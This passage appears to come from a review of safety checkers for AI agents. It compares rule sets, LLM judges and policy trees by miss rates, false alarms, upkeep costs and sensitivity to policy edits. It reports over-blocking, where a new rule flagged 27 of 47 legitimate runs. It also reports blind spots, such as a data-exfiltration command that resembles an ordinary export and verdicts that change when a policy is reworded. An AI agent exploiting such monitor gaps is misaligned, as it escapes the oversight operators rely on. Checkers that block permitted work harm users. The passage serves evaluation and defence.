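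How a system combines its evaluators' verdicts can matter as much as the evaluators themselves. *AgentTrust* (Yang, 2026) compared rules alone with rules plus an LLM judge on 630 actions. Adding the judge, which could override the rules only when it was confident, cut misses from 6.1% to 0.9% and left false alarms at 2.1%. When an earlier version consulted the judge on every action, false alarms rose from 2.3% to 9.0%.

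Adding a rule can also block more legitimate work than tests on clean runs suggest. *trajectory-judge* (2026) added a rule on the required order of steps to a checker with eight rules. The new rule caught all 50 planted cases of a wrong tool and raised no false alarms on clean test runs, but it also flagged 27 of the 47 runs by a working agent that the original eight rules had passed.

Im's study is the independent evidence here, and its results are less favorable than most developers' figures. Its strictest judge failed most of the correct conversations.

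### Upkeep when tools or rules change

In rule-based systems, most of the work is writing the policy. Ravindran and Deochake found that their solver's running time was negligible, and that the larger burden was choosing a vocabulary, writing the rules, defining exceptions and checking the results.

Language models can do some of this work cheaply. For *ActPlane*, a model translated 607 written policies into rules for $0.028 each, compared with an estimated $11 for an engineer. After the model revised the rules once, they corrected 26 of the 28 violations they had previously failed to correct. But the model had received evidence from those 28 runs before revising the rules, so the result doesn't show how well they would handle new violations. Software updates can also create work, since ActPlane failed to load on some kernel versions when Toyoda and colleagues tested it independently.

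More rules don't help if a harmful action and a harmless one look the same. Yang wrote an extra pack of rules for cloud services, which raised accuracy on a realistic set of actions from 48% to 56%. Accuracy on database actions stayed at 29%, because a command that copies a table to an attacker can closely resemble an ordinary export.

An administrator can add a rule to an LLM judge immediately by writing it in plain English, but someone has to test whether the judge applies it correctly. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) found that rewording a policy without changing its meaning changed some verdicts, and that which of the four judges was most sensitive to rewording depended on the policy. An administrator who edits only the wording of a policy may therefore change what the agent can do.

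Hu and colleagues tested edits to Jev-Guard's policy without retraining the model. Moving a leaf in the policy tree changed none of 200 routing decisions. Adding a new level of branches reduced correct routing from 95% to 86%. All the new errors were in cybersecurity, where the number of correctly routed cases fell from 40 to 22 out of 50. When they shortened the permitted data storage time from 90 days to 30, one of the model's two outputs correctly flagged all six newly forbidden actions, but the other still labeled them compliant.

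Dividing a policy into parts should make it easier to maintain, since each owner can change one part and test it alone. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't measured this benefit for their tree. The Jev-Guard edits suggest that the benefit depends on clear boundaries between the parts, because adding a branch in one place disrupted decisions about cases whose own rules hadn't changed.
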